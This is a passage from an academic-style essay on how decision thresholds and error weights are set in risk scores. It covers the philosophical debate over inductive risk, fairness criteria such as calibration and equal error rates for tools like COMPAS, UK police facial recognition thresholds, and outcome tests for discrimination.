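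Other people are affected too. The report that Crimbrary quotes found that a county detention rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a poverty rate 1.05 to 1.41 points higher. The same error may also harm some groups more than others. Russell asks whether a false positive should count for more when the person is black, given a history of excessive involvement in the justice system.

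### Whether scientists have to choose a weight

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing errors. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. According to Rudner, the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. In the terms used here, scientists need a threshold for accepting a hypothesis, and choosing that threshold requires a value of c.

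Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He argued that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. Someone who plans to give a polio vaccine to children needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than someone who plans to give it to animals, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both.

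Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's own confidence.

A developer who supplies a calibrated score and leaves the threshold to the user follows Jeffrey's advice. A magistrate deciding on detention and an agency offering job training can then use the same score. Russell notes that a false positive does less harm when a flag leads to mentoring or help finding work, so the agency can reasonably use a much lower threshold than the magistrate.

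In practice, the division of labour is less clear. COMPAS labels scores above 4 as medium or high risk, and someone had to choose that cutoff. Berk and colleagues' arraignment algorithm outputs forecasts with the 8-to-1 ratio built in, so a magistrate who disagrees with the ratio can't simply apply a different one to the forecast. Even a developer who publishes only probabilities has to choose between imperfect models, and the choice can depend on c. In the breast cancer example, the model with the worst overall Brier score was the best for the range of thresholds doctors use.

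In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue, and a tendency to err in one direction would make dioxin look safer or more dangerous. The developer of a risk score faces similar choices, such as whether to count an arrest that never led to charges as reoffending.

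Jeffrey's reply is therefore convincing for the final threshold but not for everything that comes before it. Developers don't need to know the exact weight, but they need a rough idea of the range users will consider. Berk and colleagues argue that the political process should decide the trade-offs, rather than statisticians or criminologists. Russell would also give a say to front-line workers and the communities the system affects.

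Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, applies a distinction similar to Jeffrey's to the dispute about COMPAS. In Hellman's view, equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates concern what to do. But if belief is all or nothing, deciding what to believe also requires its own threshold.

### Weighing truth against error in belief

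William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or believe every truth by believing everything. James thought people may reasonably differ in how they balance the two aims.

Kenny Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), and Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), turned this idea into a threshold for belief. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and having no belief on the matter is worth 0. For a claim with probability p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive when

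p > W/(R + W)

The formula has the same form as the one for c. A false belief corresponds to a false positive, and failing to believe a truth corresponds to a false negative, which has weight R. With W = R, a person should believe whatever is more likely than not. With W = 10R, the threshold is 10/11, the same as when Blackstone's ratio is read as a weight.

For belief, unlike classification, W can't be less than R. If it were, the threshold would be below one half, and a person could believe both a claim and its negation. A classifier can use a c below one half without this problem because it either flags someone or doesn't.

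Both theories add up errors one at a time, so the best set of beliefs can be inconsistent. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone with W = 10R should believe of every ticket that it will lose, even though one must win. With R = 1, these beliefs score 99 − 10 = 89, compared with 0 for having no beliefs about the tickets. Easwaran accepts that a rational person can have inconsistent beliefs of this kind. Similarly, each of a classifier's flags can be the best decision even though some of them are almost certainly wrong.

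Dorst allows the threshold for belief to vary with the claim and the context. But R and W measure the value of being right, not the harm from acting on a mistake, so a court can't use them to set its error weight. A juror with W = 3R who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty would believe that the defendant is guilty, but should still vote to acquit if the standard for conviction is 91%.

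## One weight for everyone and unequal error rates between groups

An institution that has chosen an error weight can apply it to everyone. If its score is calibrated within groups, everyone then faces the same threshold, c, so two people with the same score get the same decision. Groups A and B still have very different error rates, and philosophers disagree about whether this difference is unfair.

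### How a common threshold produces unequal rates

A group's false positive rate depends on the spread of its negatives' scores around the threshold, and its false negative rate depends on the spread of its positives' scores. In the example population, the two groups have these distributions:

| Score | Negatives in A | Negatives in B | Positives in A | Positives in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 20% |
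| 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 13.3% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 13.3% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 3.3% | 53.3% | 20% |

Half of the negatives in A score 0.6 or more, but only a sixth of those in B do. This explains the gap in false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. The gap changes with the error weight:

| Error weight c | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
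|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 3.3% | 46.7% | 80% |

At all three weights, A has the higher false positive rate and B has the higher false negative rate. The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Between c = 0.3 and c = 0.7, the difference in false positive rates halves, from 33.3 to 16.7 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 1.7 to 6. An auditor using the difference could report that the higher threshold had reduced the disparity, while an auditor using the ratio could report that it had made the disparity much worse. The gaps disappear below c = 0.2, where the classifier flags everyone, and above c = 0.8, where it flags nobody.

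With a calibrated score and a common threshold, the group with the higher base rate tends to have the higher false positive rate, as in A and B and in COMPAS. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, states this as a general rule, but it has exceptions. Suppose a third group has 500 people who score 0.95 and 500 who score 0.25. Its base rate is 60%, the same as A's, but a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags only 25 of its 400 negatives, or 6%. That is well below the rate in B, even though B's base rate is only 40%. The third group's scores separate positives from negatives better, and this outweighs the effect of its higher base rate.

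### The argument that a common threshold is fair

Long argues that if an error does the same harm to everyone, fairness calls for a common threshold. Such a threshold weighs false positives against false negatives in the same way for everyone. To give A and B equal false positive rates, a court would need a lower threshold for B than for A. It could then detain someone in B at a level of risk at which it would release someone in A.

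Long's main example is a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either the top grade or the one below it. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve the top grade and 10 that don't, and Section 2 has 10 that do and 20 that don't. The teacher gives 10 lower grades in Section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them by mistake. A lower grade is therefore correct 80% of the time in both sections. But 10% of the papers that deserve the top grade in Section 1 don't get it, compared with 40% in Section 2.

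A student in Section 2 who wrongly received the lower grade might complain that the marking is unfair to that section. Long replies that this student has no reason to prefer Section 1, because the teacher would have marked the same paper the same way there. Long argues that unequal rates are not grounds for a complaint of unfairness if they give nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group. The group with the lower false positive rate can even be the one marked more harshly. If the teacher marked Section 1 slightly more harshly, and 3 of its 12 lower grades were mistakes, its false positive rate would be 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%, but the student would now be better off in Section 2.

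Long doesn't say so, but the example assumes that the deserving papers in Section 2 are closer to the borderline than those in Section 1. In Section 1, 18 of the 20 top grades are correct, but in Section 2 only 6 of the 10 are. A teacher who applies one standard to every paper would get these results only if the assumption held. If the deserving papers in both sections were equally good, the fourfold difference in error rates would suggest that the teacher was treating the sections differently, and the student would have a reason to switch.

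Long also considers a programme that pays cash to people at high risk of rearrest, so a false positive benefits the person who receives it. In Broward County, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants. The programme would then turn some of them away while paying white defendants with the same risk. Long thinks nobody would call this fairer.

Long suggests that equal false positive rates seem fair to so many people because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose the organiser of a caving trip knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but has to leave out 30 of them. A fair lottery would give each person a one-in-five chance of exclusion. A court can't run such a lottery among people who won't reoffend, because it doesn't know who they are.

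### Coins, rooms and people far from the threshold

Error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then go to one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

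| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers the predictor perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the best possible information. Yet its error rates, predictive values and positive prediction rates differ between the rooms. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one can be evidence that something is wrong.

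The second room has more errors because its coins are all close to the threshold. Hedden connects this to infra-marginality, a problem that Ayres discussed in 2002 and that Corbett-Davies and Goel brought into the debate about algorithms in 2018. In their view, a fair rule treats marginal cases alike, meaning that the least risky person it flags is equally risky in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin. Suppose the police arrested 400 more people in group A, in addition to the 1,000 already there, and none of the 400 posed any risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the court would release all 400 and treat everyone else as before. The false positive rate in A would fall from 50% to 25%, because there would still be 200 false positives but 800 negatives instead of 400. Group A would appear to be treated better even though 400 more of its members had been arrested for no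 good reason.

Defenders of equalized odds can reply that the coin example counts the wrong things as errors. If predictions should be judged by a person's actual risk at the time of the decision, predicting heads for a coin labelled 0.75 is correct even if the coin lands tails. By this standard, both rooms have error rates of zero, so equalized odds holds.

The revised criterion can still detect poor information about one group. Suppose the 200 people in A who score 0.4 are really 100 people with a risk of 0.2 and 100 with a risk of 0.6, while all other scores match people's actual risks. The score is still calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 misses 100 of the 800 people in A whose risk is above 0.5, and nobody in B. This seems closer to what people mean by an unfair burden of error. But nobody can observe actual risks, so an auditor couldn't calculate the revised rates from records of who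 was rearrested.

A coin's label is the chance for that particular coin, while a real risk score is the rate of the outcome among people with similar recorded characteristics. The designer chooses which characteristics to use. If the designer used only group membership, everyone in A would get a score of 0.6. This score is calibrated, since 60% of the people in A are positive, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag all 1,000 of them and raise the false positive rate from 50% to 100%.

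Calibration and a common threshold are therefore not enough to make a procedure fair. Long accepts this, and grants that people can legitimately complain that a calibrated score is less accurate than it could be, or that someone chose it to disadvantage their group. The jump in the false positive rate would be a good reason to investigate, even if equal rates are not the goal.

### Groups that influence the evidence

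Hedden acknowledges that a person's room also differs from their race in that it has no effect on their coin, whereas race affects people's income, where they live and how often the police stop them. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) build a criterion on this difference in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*. They agree that the predictor and the teacher treat people fairly, but they say this is because moving someone to the other room or section would not change the result.

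Di Bello and colleagues apply the same test to an example from Beigang. A court treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Muslims tend to be younger than Christians in one county and older in another, so the false conviction rate is higher for Muslims in the first county and for Christians in the second. By the standard of equal error rates, the same procedure would be biased against a different religion in each county. Since religion doesn't determine anyone's age, Di Bello and colleagues see no religious bias in either county, although using age may be unfair to the young.

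Equal error rates can also hide bias. For example, a jury might convict black defendants more readily, while prosecutors bring weak cases against black people but only strong ones against white people. The weak cases add clearly innocent black defendants, which lowers the false conviction rate for black defendants and can cancel the effect of the jury's prejudice on that rate.

Di Bello and colleagues propose that, among innocent people, a change of group should not change the probability of conviction. With "flag" for a conviction and "negative" for innocence, the condition is

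P(flag | do(group = A), do(negative)) = P(flag | do(group = B), do(negative))

The "do" notation, from the theory of causal models, means setting a variable to a value by intervention, without changing whatever normally causes it, and then following the effects. Replacing the interventions with ordinary observations gives the usual requirement of equal false positive rates. Holding innocence fixed excludes any effect that group membership has through making people more or less likely to commit the crime.

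Under this criterion, the numbers for groups A and B are not enough to determine whether a common threshold is fair. Suppose a court uses low income as evidence of guilt. If employers discriminate against members of A and this lowers their incomes, the criterion is violated, because being in A raises an innocent person's risk of conviction. It is not violated if income merely happens to be correlated with group membership. To correct a violation, the court may have to take group membership into account explicitly. For example, if segregation means that black people live closer to high-crime areas, witnesses may see innocent black people near crime scenes more often. Di Bello and colleagues would then give the same eyewitness testimony less weight against a black defendant.

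This explains the coin example better than the claim that error rates never matter. But it requires a causal model of how race affects the evidence, and people who disagree about fairness will often disagree about the model too. Di Bello and colleagues also limit their argument to trials and leave open how far it extends. Extending it to risk scores would be difficult, since a score relies on facts such as past arrests, many of which race may influence.

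### Calibration as a condition for good decisions

Calibration within groups is the only criterion that the coin example does not rule out. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, use decision theory to examine when fairness requires it. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which normally means that it leaves one social group worse off than another.

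Loi and Heitz first consider a film recommendation service that gives each user a probability p of liking a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is 2p − 1, so users should watch when p is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men who follow this rule will watch films they should have skipped and skip films they should have watched. Loi and Heitz argue that this discriminates against men.

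Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose the service leads men and women to watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the true probability of liking these films is about 0.1 for men and 0.4 for women. The expected loss per film is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides whether to grant parole. The judge has a calibrated score but uses different thresholds for men and women so that both have the same error rates. The resulting high-risk and low-risk labels have different predictive values for men and women, so they are not calibrated between groups. Loi and Heitz argue that nobody suffers discrimination, because the only harm they count is the detention of someone who would not have reoffended, and men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to suffer it.

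That conclusion depends on which people the average includes. If groups A and B both had a false positive rate of 50%, there would be 200 wrongful detentions per 1,000 people in A and 300 in B, because B has more negatives. The average harm would be equal among people who would not reoffend but unequal among all defendants. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other requirements. Their example shows that fairness may not require labels to have equal predictive value, but the judge in it still needs a calibrated score to know what each threshold means.

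### What a common threshold takes for granted

A common threshold applies the same error weight to everyone only if the score is calibrated in each group. Long imagines that a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A court that detained everyone with an 8 would in effect be using a lower threshold for black defendants. In the example population, suppose the score overstated every risk in group A by 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then work like a threshold of 0.3 for group A and wrongly flag 80% of the group's negatives instead of 50%.

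The score must also predict the right outcome. COMPAS predicts rearrest, but courts want to know about reoffending, and Long thinks it quite plausible that biased policing distorts the relationship between them. Suppose the police arrest 60% of the people who reoffend in one group and 40% in another, and never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended. A 30% chance of rearrest then means a 50% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 75% chance in the second. Using the same rearrest threshold of 0.3 for both groups would be much stricter on the more heavily policed group. Checking the score against arrest records would not reveal this, because the score would be perfectly calibrated for arrests.

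The last condition is that the ratio between the harms of the two errors is the same in every group. Long concedes that this may be false, because there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities. Different thresholds for different groups might then be justified, or even required.

Suppose the two errors are equally harmful in groups A and B, so the four-cost formula gives c = 0.5 for both. If a false positive did twice as much harm in one group, that group's c would be 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

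| Group in which false positives do double harm | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | False positive rates, A and B | False negative rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% and 16.7% | 16.7% and 50% |
| A | 0.67 | 0.5 | 20% and 16.7% | 46.7% and 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% and 3.3% | 16.7% and 80% |

The best thresholds happen to bring the error rates close together if the extra harm is in group A, but push them further apart if it is in group B. A difference in harm can therefore justify different thresholds, but it doesn't make equal error rates the goal.

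False negatives may also be worse in one group. If the victims of reoffending mostly belong to the offender's community, a community that suffers more from wrongful detention might also suffer more from crime. If both harms were doubled in A, its c would return to 0.5. Long does not settle which harms to include. Counting the effects on other people could have odd results, such as making us more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people would miss them.

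Long also allows that each false positive may do more harm when a community already has many of them. The false positive rate would then matter because it would help determine how much harm each error does. The assumption that errors simply add up would also fail, so no fixed value of c would describe the harm.

These concessions allow people who accept Long's argument to still disagree considerably about thresholds. They also mean that a common threshold isn't automatically neutral, because a court that uses one assumes that the ratio between the harms of the two errors is the same for every group. The court needs evidence for that assumption, just as a court that uses different thresholds needs evidence that the ratio differs.

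### A disputed threshold in UK police facial recognition

British police use facial recognition software to search for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and officers see the best matches above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

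The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests, which used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. A false positive here is a search that returns at least one candidate even though the person isn't in the database. A hit is a search that correctly finds someone who is in the database.

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, black |
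|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for black women, 0.4% for black men and 0.1% for white women. The rate for black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, but this ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself. The difference between the two rates, almost ten percentage points, is much more reliable.

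The gap came from the quality of the scores, not from base rates. The software gave high similarity scores to pictures of different people more often when those people were black or Asian, especially black women. The laboratory had filled the database with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women, so no group had more images in which to find a chance resemblance. Hit rates at 0.80 were almost the same for all three ethnic groups, between 98.7% and 99.4%.

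Even with equal base rates, the same similarity score is much weaker evidence of a match for black women than for white women. Suppose that one search in ten in each group is for someone in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, about 99% of searches for white women that return a candidate would be for someone in the database, compared with only 53% for black women. Long's and Hedden's defence of a common threshold assumes calibrated scores, so it doesn't apply here. Applying a single error weight to everyone would first require converting similarity into a probability, which would mean a higher similarity threshold for black women.

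Better software can also reduce such a gap. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 of a product whose current version was 5.9. The manufacturer says that later versions are much less biased. The Home Office reports that a replacement from another supplier can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

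The dispute about the threshold began before these results were public. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the council refused to say what threshold is now in use.

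The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, since some of the missing matches would have been false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the test photographs were generally good, and police images vary more in quality. The higher threshold also hurt fairness. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 13.1% of black people who were in the database, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people.

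The forces and their critics were also weighing harms to different people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. That person is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, if searches had the same demographic mix as arrests, black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for only about 1% of arrests in its figures.

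The harm from a false match depends on what officers do next. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. A year later, the police inspectorate found weaknesses in the checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, some investigators didn't know that a match is not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

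## Whether the ratio of errors reveals the weight

Many institutions never state an error weight. Their errors are often on record, but the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an unreliable guide to the weight, because it also depends on how many people in each group have high or low risks. A court that makes two false positives for every false negative may not consider a false positive only half as bad, and a court whose ratio differs between groups may still value their members' liberty equally. Researchers who study police searches and bail have therefore tried to estimate the threshold itself.

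### Treatment equality

Berk and colleagues define treatment equality as having the same ratio of false negatives to false positives, by count, in every group. They also call this the cost ratio, and take 2 to 1 to mean that a false positive is twice as costly as a false negative, which would make c = 2/3.

They illustrate the idea with their invented parole data, in which a positive is someone who fails on parole.

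| | Women | Men | Men, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| True negatives | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| False negatives per false positive | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Error weight, if this is the cost ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Before tuning, the false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for women and for men. Berk and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrongly predicting failure is twice as costly when the person is a man. They created the men's table by doubling the number of positives in the women's table and changing nothing else. With the same false negative rate, twice as many positives produce twice as many false negatives, even if errors about men and women are judged the same way.

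Tuning brings the men's ratio back to 1 to 1. It also makes predictions of success equally reliable for both sexes, but the false negative rate is now 20% for men and 40% for women. The tuned classifier produces 200 fewer false negatives among men with no additional false positives, whereas a lower weight on false positives would lower the threshold and normally add false positives. The tuned table therefore reflects better predictions for men, and its ratio is not evidence of a new weight either.

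Berk and Kuchibhotla define cost ratio parity as the requirement that the relative costs of the two errors be the same for each group. Taken literally, this constrains the weight, but they too calculate an "empirical cost ratio" by counting errors. In their arraignment study, they weighted the training cases so that false positives would outnumber false negatives by roughly eight to one. They trained the algorithm only on the records of white offenders, then used it to make forecasts for both races.

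| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 11,246 | 34,206 |
| False negatives | 1,527 | 4,137 |
| False positives per false negative | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 44% | 36% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The two groups' error ratios are close to equal when computed from counts, but when computed from rates, the ratio for black offenders is about 1.75 times the ratio for white offenders. People who agree that error ratios should be equal could therefore still disagree about whether this algorithm meets that standard.

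### Error ratio parity

Hellman prefers to state the error ratio in rates, so error ratio parity holds when the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is the same for each group. Hellman argues for it by treating two kinds of rule as expressions of the same standard for action. A court can convict once it is sufficiently sure of guilt, which is a confidence rule, or at a particular balance between the two errors, such as Blackstone's ten to one, which is an error-ratio rule.

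A jury that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a white defendant, but convicted a black defendant whenever guilt was more likely than not, would be treating them unequally. Hellman argues that one could equally describe this as giving Blackstone's protection to white defendants and withholding it from black ones. Unequal error ratios therefore look like evidence of unequal standards. Airport officers may search people on slight suspicion because missing a terrorist could be deadly. Hellman worries that COMPAS seems to treat black defendants this way while giving white defendants Blackstone's protection.

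An invented disease test, given to 100 people in each of two groups, shows how far apart the ratios can be:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 16 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| False negatives | 6 | 22 |
| True negatives | 14 | 57 |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 76% |

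The ratio is 46 times as high for Greens as for Blues, although a positive result is about equally reliable for both.

Hellman concedes that such a disparity doesn't prove the standards differ. The error-ratio rule is meant for people with the same amount of evidence against them, whereas a confusion table includes everyone. The ratio in the table therefore also depends on whom the police arrest, as DeKay pointed out about Blackstone's ratio.

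### One weight, different ratios

We can test this directly with groups A and B because we know the weight used to set each threshold. The next table shows what an observer would infer by treating the number of false negatives per false positive as the cost ratio.

| Actual weight | False positives and false negatives, A | Inferred weight, A | False positives and false negatives, B | Inferred weight, B |
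|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 320 and 20 | 0.06 | 280 and 80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 200 and 100 | 0.33 | 100 and 200 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 80 and 280 | 0.78 | 20 and 320 | 0.94 |

At c = 0.5, the observer would conclude that a false positive counts half as much as a false negative in A and twice as much in B. The contrast is larger in Hellman's version, where the ratio of the rates is 3 to 1 in A and 1 to 3 in B. The inference can also fail when the groups are pooled. With c = 0.3, the pooled population has 600 false positives and 100 false negatives, from which the observer would infer a weight of 0.14.

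The weight determines a ratio of errors only for people at the threshold. Of 100 people with a calibrated score of exactly c, 100c are positive, so flagging them all adds 100(1 − c) false positives and prevents 100c false negatives. The ratio of false positives added to false negatives prevented is therefore (1 − c)/c, the inverse of the cost ratio. At c = 0.5, it is one to one in both groups. Hellman's two rules are equivalent for people at the threshold.

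The totals in a confusion table also include everyone further away:

- False positives are the sum, over all scores above the threshold, of (number of people) × (1 − score).
- False negatives are the sum, over all scores below the threshold, of (number of people) × score.

In group A, the 400 people who score 0.8 account for 80 of the 200 false positives. Every court with a weight below 0.8 would flag them, so their errors don't help distinguish a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.7. In group B, the 400 people who score 0.2 account for 80 of the 200 false negatives, and every court with a weight above 0.2 would not flag them.

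Because Hellman's measure uses rates, it also depends on who is arrested. Arresting 400 more people in A who posed no risk, as in the earlier example, would halve the group's false positive rate but leave the error counts at 200 and 100. The measure would fall from 3 to 1.5, even though the court had treated everyone else as before.

Equalising the ratios, as treatment equality requires, would mean using unequal weights. To make one false positive per false negative in both groups, a classifier could flag everyone in A who scores 0.8 and two thirds of those who score 0.6. In B it would flag everyone who scores 0.6 or more and one third of those who score 0.4. Each group would then have 160 errors of each kind, or 20 more in total than with a common threshold of 0.5. The thresholds would be 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, so a false positive would have more weight in A than in B.

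### What a confusion table can reveal

The columns of a confusion table contain some information about the weight. If a classifier flags everyone whose calibrated score is above c, the average risk is at least c among the flagged and at most c among the unflagged. The weight must therefore lie between the share of positives among the unflagged and the positive predictive value. The next table uses ProPublica's figures for COMPAS to compare this range with the weight an observer would infer from the error counts.

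| Example | Group | Weight inferred from error counts | Range that fits the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, before tuning | Women | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| | Men | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Disease test | Greens | 0.23 | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| | Blues | 0.81 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| COMPAS | Black defendants | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| | White defendants | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.59 |

In each example, some single weight fits both groups. For the disease test, the weights inferred from the error counts fall outside the possible ranges. A doctor who used c = 0.23 would also treat the Greens who test negative, since 30% of them are sick.

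The ranges are also too wide to rule out unequal weights. COMPAS's figures would fit a weight of 0.40 for black defendants and 0.57 for white defendants just as well as a weight of 0.50 for both. Only ranges that don't overlap would show that the weights differ.

An auditor who has an algorithm's scores can do better by looking at people just above and below the cutoff. If people at the cutoff turn out positive equally often in both groups, the algorithm is applying the same threshold to both. This check becomes harder once courts use the scores, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended.

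### Unequal ratios as a reason to investigate

Hellman gives up the claim that unequal ratios prove unfairness but argues that they still matter when the groups have a history like that of black and white Americans. Unequal ratios show how differences in base rates affect people, which is a reason to spend more on finding out whether biased policing has distorted the recorded base rates.

Even accurate data may carry an old injustice into a new decision. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Suppose people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and black defendants left school early more often because their schools were worse. A court that uses education to predict reoffending would then treat them worse because someone had already treated them badly. A parole board might also keep someone in prison longer because being abused as a child had made that person more likely to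 reoffend.

These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to the base rates and predictors whether or not the error ratios are equal. Berk and Kuchibhotla's algorithm nearly achieves parity in counts, yet they still worry that past policing gave black offenders longer arrest records. An auditor who investigated only when the counts were unbalanced might never have looked into this. An unequal ratio is best treated as one possible reason to investigate.

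Hellman also responds to the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who thinks the comparison should include people the algorithm never scores. In much violent crime, the victim and offender are the same race, so detaining dangerous black defendants may protect other black people. Huq would ask whether crime control does a minority group as a whole more harm than good.

Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives poor grades to many well-prepared men. Unprepared men who didn't take the exam may benefit, because they face less competition for jobs. Nobody would say that this makes the exam fair to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, benefits to other black people can't cancel unfairness to the black defendants whom an algorithm scores.

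The reply is persuasive about compensation, but the exam differs from detention because bad grading helps unprepared men only by accident, while detention is meant to protect potential victims. Victims' losses are already part of the cost of a false negative, and Hellman includes the danger of releasing someone when describing how a court should balance the errors. Huq's concern can therefore affect the choice of weight, even if it can't justify applying that weight unequally.

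### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, a way to detect unequal standards from the results of decisions. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, their loans should be repaid more often than loans to white applicants. For police searches, the test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker suspicion. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the test as one of the most popular methods for detecting discrimination.

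If carrying contraband is the positive outcome and a search is a flag, the hit rate is the positive predictive value. It is an average over everyone above the threshold, so infra-marginality affects it as well as error rates. At a common threshold of 0.5, group A's predictive value is slightly higher than group B's, so someone using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that B faced a lower threshold.

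Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example with a larger gap. In it, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers but only 50% of searches of black drivers.

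They also construct two situations that can't be distinguished by comparing search rates and hit rates. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. The threshold for red drivers is 30% in both situations. The threshold for blue drivers is 35% in the first, so officers discriminate against red drivers, and 25% in the second, so they discriminate against blue drivers. Blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second situation, which raises the average risk of those above the threshold.

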